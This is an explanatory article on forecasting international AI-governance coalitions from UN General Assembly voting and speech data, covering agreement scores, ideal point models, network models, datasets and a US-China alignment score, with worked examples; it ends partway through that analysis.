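# Forecasting coalitions in international AI governance from UN voting and speech data

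## Background: what is forecast and what the UN records

Forecasting coalitions in AI governance means predicting which states will join an agreement on artificial intelligence, adopt a set of controls, or side with one group of partners against another. The United Nations is one large source of evidence for such forecasts, because almost every government votes, sponsors texts and gives a speech there each year. Political scientists have long used the votes to estimate ideal points, numbers that represent each state's preferred position on a common scale, and have used these to study foreign policy. The practical question for AI is whether a forecaster who knew only how states had behaved at the UN could predict which of them would join a new agreement proposed by a few governments.

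Joining a coalition on AI governance can mean signing a declaration, ratifying a treaty, adopting export controls or entering a technology bloc. A government that signs a declaration endorses a statement of principles and little more. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A treaty goes further, because a state that ratifies it as well as signing it takes on legal duties. Under export controls, a government uses national law to forbid or license the sale of certain goods, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them, and its own companies lose the sales. A technology bloc is a group of states that coordinate on AI, chips and their supply and keep rivals out. Membership of a bloc is the hardest outcome to determine, because some blocs have no list of members and analysts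 must judge from purchases, investments and security promises, so they can reasonably disagree about whether a given state belongs.

### How the General Assembly decides

The General Assembly has 193 members, each with one vote. Under its Rules of Procedure (United Nations, 2025), the agenda is divided among six Main Committees, which cover disarmament and security; economics; social and humanitarian affairs; decolonisation and special political questions; the budget; and law. Every member may sit on every committee. A committee debates drafts and sends those it approves to the plenary, the meeting of the full Assembly, for adoption as resolutions. States can therefore vote on the same text twice, some weeks apart. Other drafts go straight to the plenary.

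Most General Assembly resolutions need a simple majority of the states voting yes or no. Recommendations on peace and security, the budget and a few other subjects need two thirds. Apart from budget decisions, resolutions are non-binding recommendations, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains. The Assembly seeks wide agreement partly because it relies on governments to carry out its resolutions willingly.

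The General Assembly adopted 342 resolutions in 2024 and voted on only 95 of them, or 28 per cent, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*. It adopted the other 247 without a vote, which happens when no delegation asks for one. These adoptions are hard to interpret. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for students who simulate UN meetings, a government with considerable objections may still go along with a text because the vast majority wants it, even though it would find it difficult to vote yes. In August 2025 the Assembly settled the terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Switzerland's foreign ministry, the FDFA, lists that resolution as adopted without a vote in *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025), so there is no yes, no or abstention from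 any state.

Any representative can prevent a resolution from being adopted without a vote by requesting a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. If nobody requests one, the Assembly can still vote, but the record then holds only totals. The data available to forecasters therefore depend on how often delegations request recorded votes. In the session that opened in September 2025, they did so far more often than before. The Swiss FDFA's *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026) lists 259 resolutions up to early June 2026, of which 167 (64 per cent) went to a vote. The figure of 167 comes from counting the entries, as the ministry does not publish a total.

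Many of these texts used to pass by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, a press release on the meetings of 15 December 2025, reports that the Assembly took recorded votes on all 41 resolutions from its economic committee and on none of the 14 from its legal committee. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, regretted that delegations had called votes on almost all the social and human rights texts that had once passed by consensus. The US representative said that the United States had voted against texts it considered to recycle "performative, divisive and irrelevant issues". The extra votes are less useful to forecasters than their number suggests. On eight of the 41 economic resolutions, by a count of the Swiss list, exactly one state voted no and nobody abstained, so those votes separate one government from the rest but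 don't show how the others differ.

A state that doesn't want to vote yes or no can abstain or stay away. The rules treat abstaining members as not voting, so abstentions don't affect the majority, but they do appear in the record. For an absent state, the record is blank. When the Assembly voted in April 2025 on cooperation with the Council of Europe, the United Nations recorded 105 states in favour, 9 against, 33 abstaining and 46, close to a quarter of the membership, not voting.

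Blanks in the voting record are hard to interpret because they have different causes. Some governments stay away to avoid offending either side, and others have too few diplomats to cover every meeting. In 2024 Venezuela and Afghanistan missed all 95 votes because they had lost the right to vote for owing the UN money. South Sudan missed 80 per cent, and the average member missed 8 per cent. The State Department's *Report to Congress* measures how often each country votes with the United States, and it counts an absence as half an agreement, the same as an abstention by one side. The department acknowledges that the true alignment of countries barred from voting is unknown.

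The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025) covers recorded votes from 1946 to September 2025 in one file. It has 916,554 entries, each of them one state's vote on one resolution. The library leaves out votes on single paragraphs and on drafts that failed. This omission matters because the main dispute is often over a detail. In December 2025, an amendment to a resolution on the rights of persons with disabilities tied at 74 votes to 74, with 18 abstentions. Two days later the Assembly adopted the resolution by 176 votes to 2, so someone who saw only the final tally would conclude that states hardly disagreed.

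A state can show where it stands in two other ways. One is to sponsor a draft by formally putting its name to it. The state that starts the text invites others to sign a form, and the list stays open until the Assembly adopts the resolution. UN staff read out the late additions. Even when there is no vote, the meeting record lists every sponsor, although the published resolution does not.

The UN also records the General Debate, the speeches that open each session in late September, usually given by presidents, prime ministers or foreign ministers. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding state preferences with text as data*, assembled 7,314 of these speeches, from 1970 (70 speeches) to 2014 (193 speeches). They argue that governments speak more freely than they vote, because speeches don't decide anything and aid donors and voting blocs have less reason to apply pressure.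 A spokesperson for the German mission told them that the speeches were "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. The researchers still don't treat the speeches as candid, because governments use them to shape how others see them and choose what to leave out.

### How to judge a forecast

Accuracy, the share of states whose votes a forecaster predicts correctly, can be a very misleading measure of skill when nearly all states vote the same way. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 181 to 2, with one abstention, for a resolution on information technology and sustainable development. Anyone who had predicted a yes from every participating state would have been right about 181 of 184, or 98 per cent, without knowing anything about them. How often an outcome occurs is called its base rate, and the base rate of the more common outcome is the accuracy a forecaster would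 get by always predicting it. A model that gets 95 per cent right on such a vote does worse than always predicting yes.

Accuracy is also misleading when an outcome is rare. Suppose 10 of the 193 members adopt a new control on chip exports. A forecaster who says that nobody will do so gets 183 states right, or 95 per cent. A second forecaster names ten states, of which five adopt the control. This forecaster also makes ten mistakes (five states wrongly named and five missed), so the two accuracies are identical, but a diplomat planning a negotiation would find the second forecast much more useful. For rare outcomes, it is better to measure what share of the named states adopted the control and what share of the adopters were named.

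Accuracy also throws away confidence. A forecaster who gives a state a 51 per cent chance of joining and one who gives it 99 per cent get the same mark. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, fixes this. Write the outcome as 1 if the state joins and 0 if it doesn't, subtract it from the stated probability, square the result, and average over all the states:

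Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of states, pᵢ is the probability given to state i, and oᵢ is what happened. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Somebody who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25. Take three invented states with forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, of which only the first joins:

| State | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | joins (1) | 0.01 |
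| B | 0.6 | stays out (0) | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | stays out (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, so the Brier score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Nearly all of it comes from state B, where the forecaster gave the wrong outcome the higher probability. If B had joined, its squared gap would have been 0.16 and the score 0.07.

It is worth comparing this with the naive alternatives. If every forecast above 0.5 counts as a prediction of joining, the forecaster is right about two states out of three. Somebody who says that nobody will join is also right about two out of three. On accuracy they tie. On the Brier score the naive forecaster, who in effect gave every state a probability of 0, gets 0.33. A more sensible rival would give each state the base rate of one third, and would get 0.22. The forecast in the table beats both. (The rival has an unfair advantage, too, since in real life nobody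 knows the base rate of an agreement that hasn't opened for signature. It has to come from earlier, similar ones.)

These scores mean little if they come from the same cases the modeller used to fit the model. With enough variables, a model can reproduce any list of signatories, including the accidents in it, and then fail on the next list. An out-of-sample test therefore checks the model on cases that the modeller did not use to fit it. One version fits the model on 150 states and predicts the other 43. Because states act in groups, this test is easier than it sounds. If a model has seen how 20 members of the European Union behaved, correct predictions for the remaining seven are hardly seven separate successes. A stricter version, which matches the task of forecasting a future agreement, uses only votes and signatures from before a certain date to predict a whole agreement that came after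 it. AI agreements are so recent and so few that this version leaves very little to test on.

### The appeal of UN data, and the main doubt

That scarcity is a large part of the appeal of UN data. A list of signatories covers one document at one moment, and many governments have never had occasion to take a public position on AI chips. Nearly all governments take public positions on dozens of subjects at the General Assembly every year, in a standard format, so a forecaster can get an estimate for Paraguay or Togo as easily as for France. The record also includes votes on military uses of AI. The Swiss FDFA list has three from December 2025 alone.

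The main doubt about forecasting coalitions from UN votes is that a vote commits a government to very little. Every year the Assembly calls on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba. In 2024 it did so by 187 votes to 2, but the embargo stayed and none of the 187 had to give up anything. A year later the vote was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions, so about twenty governments had moved away from a position that had looked nearly universal. When a state joins an export control regime, its firms lose customers, rivals may pick them up, and the target country may retaliate. A government might therefore vote with Washington for years and still balk at joining, while another that votes against Washington on most things might join because its data centres run on American chips.

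A country that breaks with its regional group or ideological bloc in a UN vote can still face significant political consequences, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress*. This pressure helps the forecaster only to a point, because a vote cast out of group loyalty is a good guide to later behavior only if that loyalty holds when money is at stake. That assumption is fairly safe for a declaration of principles, which involves little money, but risky for export controls.

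General Assembly votes also don't measure a country's capacity. The Netherlands and Uruguay each have one vote, but the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A coalition to control those machines needs the Dutch government, whatever its voting record.

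## Estimating state positions from General Assembly votes

Before using voting records in a forecast, a researcher has to condense them. A state that took part in every vote in 2024 has a record of 95 entries, each a yes, a no or an abstention, and 193 such records are too many to compare by eye. The quickest method is to score how often each pair of states agrees. Researchers still use these scores widely, but the scores can rise or fall when no government has changed its position, which is a serious flaw for forecasting. Political scientists developed the ideal point model largely to address this problem.

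### Scoring pairs of states

The simplest score is the share of votes on which two states made the same choice. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar used it in a 2000 study of foreign aid to measure how friendly each recipient was with the United States or Japan. The score treats a yes and an abstention as disagreeing just as much as a yes and a no.

The S score, which the political scientists Signorino and Ritter proposed in 1999, allows for degree. Code a no as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3. Then take the gap between the two states' codes on each vote, average the gaps, and subtract the average from 1:

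S = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |xᵥ − yᵥ|

Here N is the number of votes in which both states took part, and xᵥ and yᵥ are their codes on vote v. Two states that always agree score 1, and two that always take opposite sides score −1. Some researchers square the gaps or rescale the result, so S scores from different articles aren't always comparable. If one state always votes yes and the other always abstains, the formula above gives the pair 0. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), which had AI chatbots vote on old UN resolutions and compared them with states, uses a version that gives the same pair 0.75.

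S can also produce strange results. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, calculated it from alliances, as most researchers then did, and found the United Kingdom closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War. Because alliances are rare, there were many countries with which neither the United Kingdom nor China had one, and S counts each of these as agreement.

Most states vote yes on most General Assembly resolutions. Chupilkin collected 5,555 adopted resolutions from 1946 to 2025 on which states did not all vote alike. Mexico voted yes on 92.6 per cent of those it voted on and Indonesia on 91.4 per cent. If the two had voted independently at those rates, both would still have voted yes about 85 per cent of the time.

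Häge's remedy is to compare the disagreement between two states with the amount that chance alone would produce:

A = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the two voted at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative score means less than chance. Everything then depends on what "at random" means. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, work through an invented record of ten resolutions for the United States and the Soviet Union. The two both vote yes on four and both abstain on one. They take opposite sides on three, and are one step apart (an abstention against a yes or a no) on the remaining two. If a single step counts as half a disagreement, Dₒ is (3 + 1)/10, or 0.4. Four assumptions about chance then give four scores:

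| Measure | Assumption about random voting | Dₑ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | Half yes, half no, never abstain | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | Yes, no and abstain equally likely | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each state keeps its own rates | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Scott's pi | Both states share their average rates | 0.40 | 0.00 |

S is arithmetically the same as a chance correction in which states are expected to vote no half the time, although Signorino and Ritter didn't design it as one. No UN member votes that way, at least over the long run. Kappa and pi use the states' actual voting rates, and on this record they show almost no agreement beyond chance.

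The choice of similarity measure, and of whether to count resolutions adopted without a vote, can change what a study finds. Häge and Hug reran Alesina and Dollar's analysis of American aid, replacing the share of identical votes with S and then with kappa. They calculated each measure twice, once from recorded votes only and once counting every adoption without a vote as a unanimous yes. Of the four versions, only kappa with the unanimous votes included showed a statistically significant link between voting with the United States and receiving American aid. Alesina and Dollar's result for aid in general also held up poorly, and Häge and Hug concluded that there was very little evidence that voting affects aid.

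### Agreement can change when no state has moved

The more serious problem for forecasting is that changes in the agenda can shift similarity scores even when no government changes its views. Suppose states A and B both vote yes on every development resolution, but on every Middle East resolution A votes yes and B votes no. In the first year the Assembly votes on 60 development resolutions and 20 on the Middle East, so A and B agree 75 per cent of the time and their S score is 0.5. The next year, after a war breaks out, it votes on 60 of each. Agreement falls to 50 per cent and S to 0.

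Correcting for chance helps with this, but unevenly. In the same example, pi falls from −0.14 to −0.33. Kappa stays at 0 in both years, but only because A votes yes on everything, which makes both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance equal to B's share of yes votes. Kappa therefore does not reflect the 60 texts a year on which they do agree.

A change in procedure can have the same effect as a change in subject. In the invented American and Soviet record, S is 0.2 over all ten resolutions. Researchers usually count only recorded votes, so if the Assembly adopts two of the ten without a vote, S drops to 0. If it adopts four without a vote, S drops to −0.33. The superpowers' views are the same in each case, and only the behaviour of third countries, which decides whether there is a consensus, has changed.

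Häge and Hug found that the share of General Assembly resolutions put to a recorded vote ranged from about 10 per cent to almost 50 per cent a year between 1945 and 2011. The share was 28 per cent in 2024 and 64 per cent in the session that opened in September 2025. If a country's agreement with the United States changed after that jump, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from governments changing their positions and how much from the additional votes.

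### The ideal point model

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, estimated a position for each state in each period instead of scoring pairs of states. They adapted a method from educational testing. A teacher can't use raw marks to compare pupils who sat different exams, because one exam may have been harder. But the teacher can estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every pupil together, then compare the abilities. In the UN version, states replace pupils and resolutions replace questions, although there are no right answers.

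Chupilkin rebuilt the model and wrote out its main equation. For state i, period t and resolution v:

Zᵢₜᵥ = βᵥ θᵢₜ + εᵢₜᵥ

The ideal point, θ, is the state's position in that period. The discrimination parameter, β, measures how strongly the resolution separates states at opposite ends of the scale. The error term, ε, is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and covers everything else that might affect a vote, such as a favour owed or a late instruction from the capital. Together, these terms determine Z, a hidden quantity that measures how far the state leans against the resolution.

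Two cut points, γ₁ and γ₂, turn Z into a vote. If Z falls below γ₁ the state votes yes, if it falls between γ₁ and γ₂ the state abstains, and if it exceeds γ₂ the state votes no. Each resolution has its own cut points. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Then:

Pr(yes) = Φ(γ₁ − βθ)

Pr(yes or abstain) = Φ(γ₂ − βθ)

Take an invented resolution with β = 1, γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 0.8, and a state at θ = −1. Its probability of voting yes is Φ(0 + 1), or 0.84. Its probability of voting yes or abstaining is Φ(0.8 + 1), or 0.96. So it abstains with probability 0.12 and votes no with probability 0.04. For a state at θ = 1, the same steps give Φ(−1) = 0.16 for a yes and Φ(−0.2) = 0.42 for a yes or an abstention. That leaves 0.26 for an abstention and 0.58 for a no. Keeping the cut points and changing β gives very different resolutions:

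| Discrimination | State | Yes | Abstain | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | θ = −1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | θ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| β = 0 | any | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| β = −1 | θ = −1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| β = −1 | θ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When β is 0, every state has the same odds of voting yes, so the vote carries no information about any state's position. When β is negative, the two sides swap votes, as they would on a text that the United States and its allies drafted.

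The researcher observes only the votes and has to estimate everything else from them. Suppose a state's position is either −1 or 1. A no vote on the resolution with β = 1 is about 16 times as likely from a state at 1 as from a state at −1. A yes vote is about five times as likely from a state at −1, while an abstention is only about twice as likely from a state at 1. The full model combines such evidence from every vote to estimate the states' positions and the resolutions' parameters together. Chupilkin did this by simulation. A program starts from guesses and, over thousands of rounds, revises each group of numbers based on the others. It discards the early rounds and averages the rest. The spread across the remaining rounds measures the uncertainty in each ideal point.

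The position of a resolution's cut points affects which states the vote helps to distinguish. In December 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. To fit that result, the cut points have to lie far towards the American end of the scale, so that almost every state is nearly certain to vote yes. The vote therefore separates the United States and one other state from the rest but gives almost no information about how Brazil differs from France. In December 2024 a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space passed by 128 votes to 50, with 8 abstentions. This vote divides the membership much nearer the middle, so it is far more useful for placing the states on either side.

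The model is less affected by the agenda problem for the same reason. In the earlier example, agreement between states A and B collapsed when the Assembly tripled its votes on the Middle East. If forty more votes of a familiar kind go the way the two states' existing positions predict, they give no reason to move either state and mostly make the gap between them more certain. However, a year crowded with one subject can still change which disagreement the line captures, and the estimates remain somewhat sensitive to the years and kinds of votes included.

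### Connecting one year to the next

So far each year stands alone, and a state that took part in only a few votes would jump about from year to year. Bailey and colleagues smooth this out with a prior, an assumption about where a state probably is before its new votes come in. Goplerud, in *A Unified Framework for Ideal Point Estimation*, identifies it as the method that Martin and Quinn published in 2002, which they developed for judges on the US Supreme Court. It takes this general form:

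θᵢₜ ~ Normal(θᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Δ)

The prior for a state's position in each period is centered on its position in the previous period, with variance Δ. A small Δ keeps the estimate close to the previous position, and a large one lets the new votes dominate. The prior hardly matters for a state that casts a hundred informative votes, but it keeps the estimate close to the previous one for a state that casts three.

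The Soviet Union's last session, which opened in 1991, shows why smoothing is useful. The UN archive holds 71 Soviet votes for that session and one by the Russian Federation. Estimating Russia's position from one vote would have put an artificial break in the series, so Chupilkin used the Soviet figure instead. But smoothing can also make a government's sudden change of course, such as after a coup, look gradual.

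Even with smoothing, a score of 1.0 may not mean the same in 1975 as in 2015. If every government drifted towards the American position over ten years, and diplomats drafted bolder resolutions to match, the pattern of votes could stay the same and nobody could detect the drift from the votes alone. The solution is to find bridging resolutions, which the Assembly passes repeatedly with almost the same wording. The model gives a bridging resolution the same β and cut points every time it comes up, so if a state goes from yes to abstention on an unchanged text, the model attributes the change to the state. Voeten had already used repeated votes as anchors in a 2004 article on how states responded to American dominance. Bailey and colleagues reported 799 pairs of matching votes, and their public files contain 753 of them. Chupilkin matched texts by computer and linked 1,360 separate votes.

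Häge and Hug particularly criticise this step, which assumes that a single dimension describes the contest in every year and that a given text divides states in the same way each time it is voted on. They cite two studies of similar methods applied to the US Congress, which found that these assumptions almost never held.

Between 2024 and 2025, about twenty governments stopped voting yes on the resolution about the American embargo of Cuba. A model that treats the two texts as a bridge, meaning a repeated vote assumed to measure the same thing each time, would naturally fit this change by moving those governments' estimated positions towards Washington's. But if they had come to treat the vote as a test of loyalty to the United States, without changing their views on the embargo, that assumption would be wrong. One failed bridge among hundreds does little damage. The danger is greater when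 many fail together, which is likely to happen in a session when delegations suddenly demand votes on dozens of texts that used to pass by consensus.

Goplerud raises a different objection, that the model assumes abstaining falls between voting yes and voting no on every resolution. This holds when a government abstains because it is torn, but not when it abstains because it rejects the whole exercise. Goplerud's alternative method drops the assumption.

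### Is the result any good?

The scale has no natural zero, unit or direction, so the modeller has to choose them. Chupilkin sets the average position at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, and orients the scale so that the United States scores higher than Russia. The distances in that study imply that the United States averaged about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean between 2001 and 2025.

Bailey and colleagues say that, compared with earlier measures, their estimates better separate real shifts in foreign policy from noise, are less affected by changes in the agenda, and look more plausible to people who know the countries. The estimates also correlate strongly with measures of liberalism. The choice between measures changes researchers' conclusions about the democratic peace, the claim that democracies rarely fight one another.

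The estimates are also reproducible. Chupilkin reran the model on the original period with the researchers' own bridges and got estimates that correlate at 0.987 with the published ones across 9,116 country-session pairs. The average difference was 0.113 standard deviations, which is small next to the gap between the United States and almost any other state but large enough to reverse the order of two states with similar estimates. The replication shows that the calculation is sound, but it doesn't test whether the ideal points predict behaviour outside the UN.

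Chupilkin's experiment with chatbots shows how ideal points differ from S. Each chatbot read the resolutions and voted on them, so it could be placed on the scale like a state. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5 was closest to China by S since 2001, but closest to Russia by ideal points. GPT-5 voted yes on 97.3 per cent of the resolutions and China on 84.8 per cent, and that alone raises the S score between them. Ideal points depend much more on the resolutions that split the membership, so they are more useful for forecasting how a state will vote when governments divide.

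### What the line measures

Bailey and colleagues interpret the scale as a state's attitude to the US-led liberal order, roughly the open markets, democratic institutions and international rules that the United States and its allies have promoted since 1945. No equation in the model refers to liberalism. The model orders states in the way that best accounts for their votes, and the researchers then label the scale by looking at which states are at each end and what else the scores correlate with.

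On 2,104 (38 per cent) of Chupilkin's 5,555 resolutions, the United States voted no while China and the Soviet Union or Russia voted yes. These resolutions deal with economic and social rights, Palestinian self-determination, decolonisation, development and arms control, and many come back year after year. A high ideal point therefore largely reflects a habit of voting with the United States on these subjects. Nothing in the construction of the scale guarantees that a state with this habit will also side with the United States on advanced chips or the testing of AI models.

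Most studies use the scores through the ideal point distance, the absolute difference between two states' ideal points in the same year:

Distanceᵢⱼₜ = |θᵢₜ − θⱼₜ|

States at 0.7 and 3.7 are both 1.5 away from a state at 2.2. The distance between two states doesn't show which one is higher. This rarely matters when one of them is the United States, since hardly any state is above it, but it matters more when one is in the middle of the scale.

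On a single line, distance from one power also largely determines distance from its rival. If one power is at 2.2 and the other at −0.6, a state at 0.8 is 1.4 from each, and any state between them that moves closer to one moves away from the other by the same amount. The scale therefore can't represent a government that is close to one power on some subjects and to its rival on others. Such a government ends up in the middle, as does one that abstains on everything. The difference matters for forecasting technology blocs because the first government makes commitments issue by issue and the second avoids them.

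### A second dimension

In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) looked for a second dimension that was stable, important and easy to interpret. They found one only from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when conflict between the richer North and the poorer South formed a separate dimension. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, two large coalitions made up mainly of developing countries, had considerable power over the agenda in those years and strongly shaped this dimension. Before and after that period, a second dimension was sometimes important, but it was unstable and hard to interpret.

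Bailey and Voeten conclude that one dimension is enough for most purposes and loses little explanatory value. They illustrate this by analyzing how changes in ideal points relate to military disputes between states. But they say researchers interested in a particular subject, such as the Middle East, human rights or arms control, may do better with estimates made for that subject alone.

AI governance could well be another exception, although Bailey and Voeten don't discuss it. Disputes over access to computing power and technical help run at least partly between rich and poor countries, much like the North–South conflict that formed a second dimension until the mid-1980s. A modeller can estimate several dimensions from thousands of resolutions, but only a handful concern AI, and an estimate from those votes alone would be mostly noise.

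### Network models

Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, object to treating states, or pairs of states, as independent. They argue that both S and ideal points neglect higher-order effects, which are patterns that involve more than two states. If Norway often agrees with Denmark, and Denmark often agrees with the Netherlands, then Norway and the Netherlands probably agree more than their individual traits would suggest. A network model estimates such links directly.

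Kim, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic Additive and Multiplicative Effects Network Model*, built one for General Assembly votes from 1983 to 2014. In outline, it splits the level of agreement between states i and j in a given year into four parts:

Agreementᵢⱼ = bxᵢⱼ + aᵢ + aⱼ + uᵢ · uⱼ + noise

The term bxᵢⱼ covers known facts about the pair, such as the distance between them, their trade, and how similar their political systems are. The additive effects aᵢ and aⱼ capture how readily each state agrees with all the others, which accounts for states that habitually vote yes. The multiplicative effect, uᵢ · uⱼ, is based on each state's position u on a map inferred from the data. Two states that lie in the same direction from the centre agree more than the other terms predict. The map has two dimensions because adding more hardly improved the fit, and the full version of the model also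 weights these dimensions. The number of states can change from year to year.

Unlike an ideal point, the model can help explain why states agree. An earlier version, *A Dynamic Additive and Multiplicative Effects Model* (2018), found that the influence of geographic distance and trade changed substantially over time. It suggests that distance probably mattered less during the Cold War because the conflict between the Soviet and Western camps overrode its effect. It also found that states with similar political systems often did not agree more than others, for example in 1990–1995, 1997–2002 and 2005–2010.

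That result and Bailey and colleagues' finding that ideal points correlate with liberalism can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues measured whether similar political systems add agreement after accounting for distance, trade and the hidden map, and the map may already capture much of what democracies have in common. Liberalism is also broader than democracy. In any case, the result is a reason not to forecast an AI coalition simply by listing democracies.

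The network approach gives a forecaster more detail. It can show that a state leans towards a particular cluster of partners, which is closer to the idea of a bloc than a point on a line. But it involves more choices, and its results are harder to reduce to one number per state. Ideal points have a big practical advantage because anyone can download them for nearly every state and year.

### The data available now

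The downloadable ideal points have changed since 2017. The July 2025 release covers 1946 to 2024 and organizes estimates by calendar year instead of by Assembly session, as earlier releases did, because sessions increasingly run into the next year and the Assembly now holds long emergency sessions on Gaza and Ukraine. One of the two main series uses only final votes on whole resolutions, including those that failed, and the other adds votes on paragraphs, amendments and motions. The two correlate at 0.985, so the choice makes little difference for most states, though it can matter in a year with dozens of extra votes on one conflict.

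The voting data used to estimate state positions have also improved. For decades, researchers relied on a collection that several generations of scholars had extended using different rules for different periods. In *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) compared the May 2021 version of that collection with the UN's own records. The collection included 100 of the 212 failed resolutions they found and, for two decades in the middle of the series, 30 recorded votes on paragraphs compared with their 311. One of the older files used to build it had swapped East and West Germany in 25 votes.

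Errors like these can change results. Fjelstul and colleagues repeated an earlier study by one of them, Kilby, of whether the Asian Development Bank lends more to countries that shift towards the American or Japanese position in UN votes. With the old data, only shifts towards the United States had a clear effect. With the new data, only shifts towards Japan did, which fits better with a bank that has always had a Japanese president. The study used agreement scores rather than ideal points, so it doesn't directly show how far the errors distorted the ideal points. The near-perfect correlation between the two ideal point series suggests that missing paragraph votes do them limited harm.

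The ideal points now draw mainly on the *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* by Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby, which covers 1946 to 2023 and contains more than 22,000 decisions and 1.2 million votes by individual countries. It also includes adoptions without a vote, which the ideal point model can't use because a text that everyone accepts doesn't help distinguish one state from another. Häge's *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* instead provides similarity scores for pairs of states (S, kappa and pi), based on UN votes up to 2015.

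The end date of a data file matters when testing forecasts, because later votes influence the estimates of earlier positions. The prior ties each period to the next, so the model estimates all of a state's positions together. The 2023 ideal point in a file that runs to 2024 is therefore slightly influenced by 2024 votes. A strict out-of-sample test on an agreement signed in November 2023 would require an older release, or running the model again on votes cast before that month. The release that ends in 2024 is safe for testing forecasts of votes in December 2025.

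## Why vote-based positions shift with the agenda, the years and the absences

A forecaster of technology blocs usually wants to know which of two powers a state is nearer to, and a single ideal point doesn't show that. Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025), four economists in the US Federal Reserve system, built an alignment score for this purpose and checked how far it moved when they changed the years and votes behind it. They published the score in a short note, *Fragmentation?*. Their longer *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2025) added tests on trade in different kinds of goods and on government measures against foreign firms. In both publications, choices that look like technical details change the results a good deal.

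### The alignment score

The score takes a state's ideal point distance from China, subtracts its distance from the United States, and divides by the sum of the two:

Alignment(s) = [D(s, China) − D(s, US)] / [D(s, China) + D(s, US)]

The United States scores 1 because its distance from itself is 0, and China scores −1 for the same reason. The country table published with the Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* shows the same values. The sign needs checking because the research company Focaldata publishes a similar scale on which the United States is −1 and China is 1.

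On a scale with the United States at 2.2 and China at −0.6, a state at 1.5 is 2.1 from China and 0.7 from the United States, so it scores (2.1 − 0.7)/(2.1 + 0.7), or 0.5. A state at 0.1 is 0.7 from China and 2.1 from the United States, so it scores −0.5. The score works as intended for these two states. But a state at −2.0, beyond China, is 1.4 from China and 4.2 from the United States, and it also scores −0.5, although it is twice as far from the United States as the second state.

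The short note describes scores near zero as balanced or neutral, yet in 2021 Iran scored −0.48 and Syria −0.46, while Thailand scored −0.96 and the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, −0.94. Iran was not more neutral than the Philippines. Its votes almost certainly put it past China, and beyond that point the formula brings scores back towards zero. Users of the table should therefore check the raw ideal points of states with middling negative scores. The table also has no row for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no votes because it isn't a UN member.

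### From 2021 to 2023

The economists took the 2021 scores, based on all votes since 1946, as their baseline and compared them with the 2023 scores from the same data. They also recalculated the 2021 scores using only votes on economic subjects, which are labelled in the data from 1971 onwards.

| Country | 2021, all votes | 2023, all votes | 2021, economic votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
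| Germany | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Netherlands | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| South Korea | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Japan | −0.32 | 0.03 | −0.39 |
| India | −0.89 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| Chile | −0.96 | −0.46 | −0.61 |
| United Arab Emirates | −0.81 | −0.84 | −0.58 |
| Russia | −0.74 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Cuba | −0.52 | −0.88 | −0.43 |
| Iran | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.39 |

In the table, 18 countries other than the United States scored above zero in 2021, and 49 did in 2023. Airaudo and colleagues read this as a shift towards the United States, strongest among the advanced economies, and suggest that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and US-China rivalry may have caused it.

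The scores fit another explanation about as well. Suppose that only China moved between the two years, away from the United States, by 35 per cent of their 2021 gap. Japan's score would then rise from −0.32 to 0.02, and Cuba's, if Cuba started out past China, would fall from −0.52 to −0.86. The published 2023 figures are 0.03 and −0.88. (This calculation uses the published scores and doesn't appear in either paper.) The match doesn't prove that China moved, because the scores would be identical if China had stood still and every other country had shifted together. The raw ideal points can better distinguish these cases, since bridging resolutions tie each year's scale to the last. The scores lose that advantage because they divide one distance by another.

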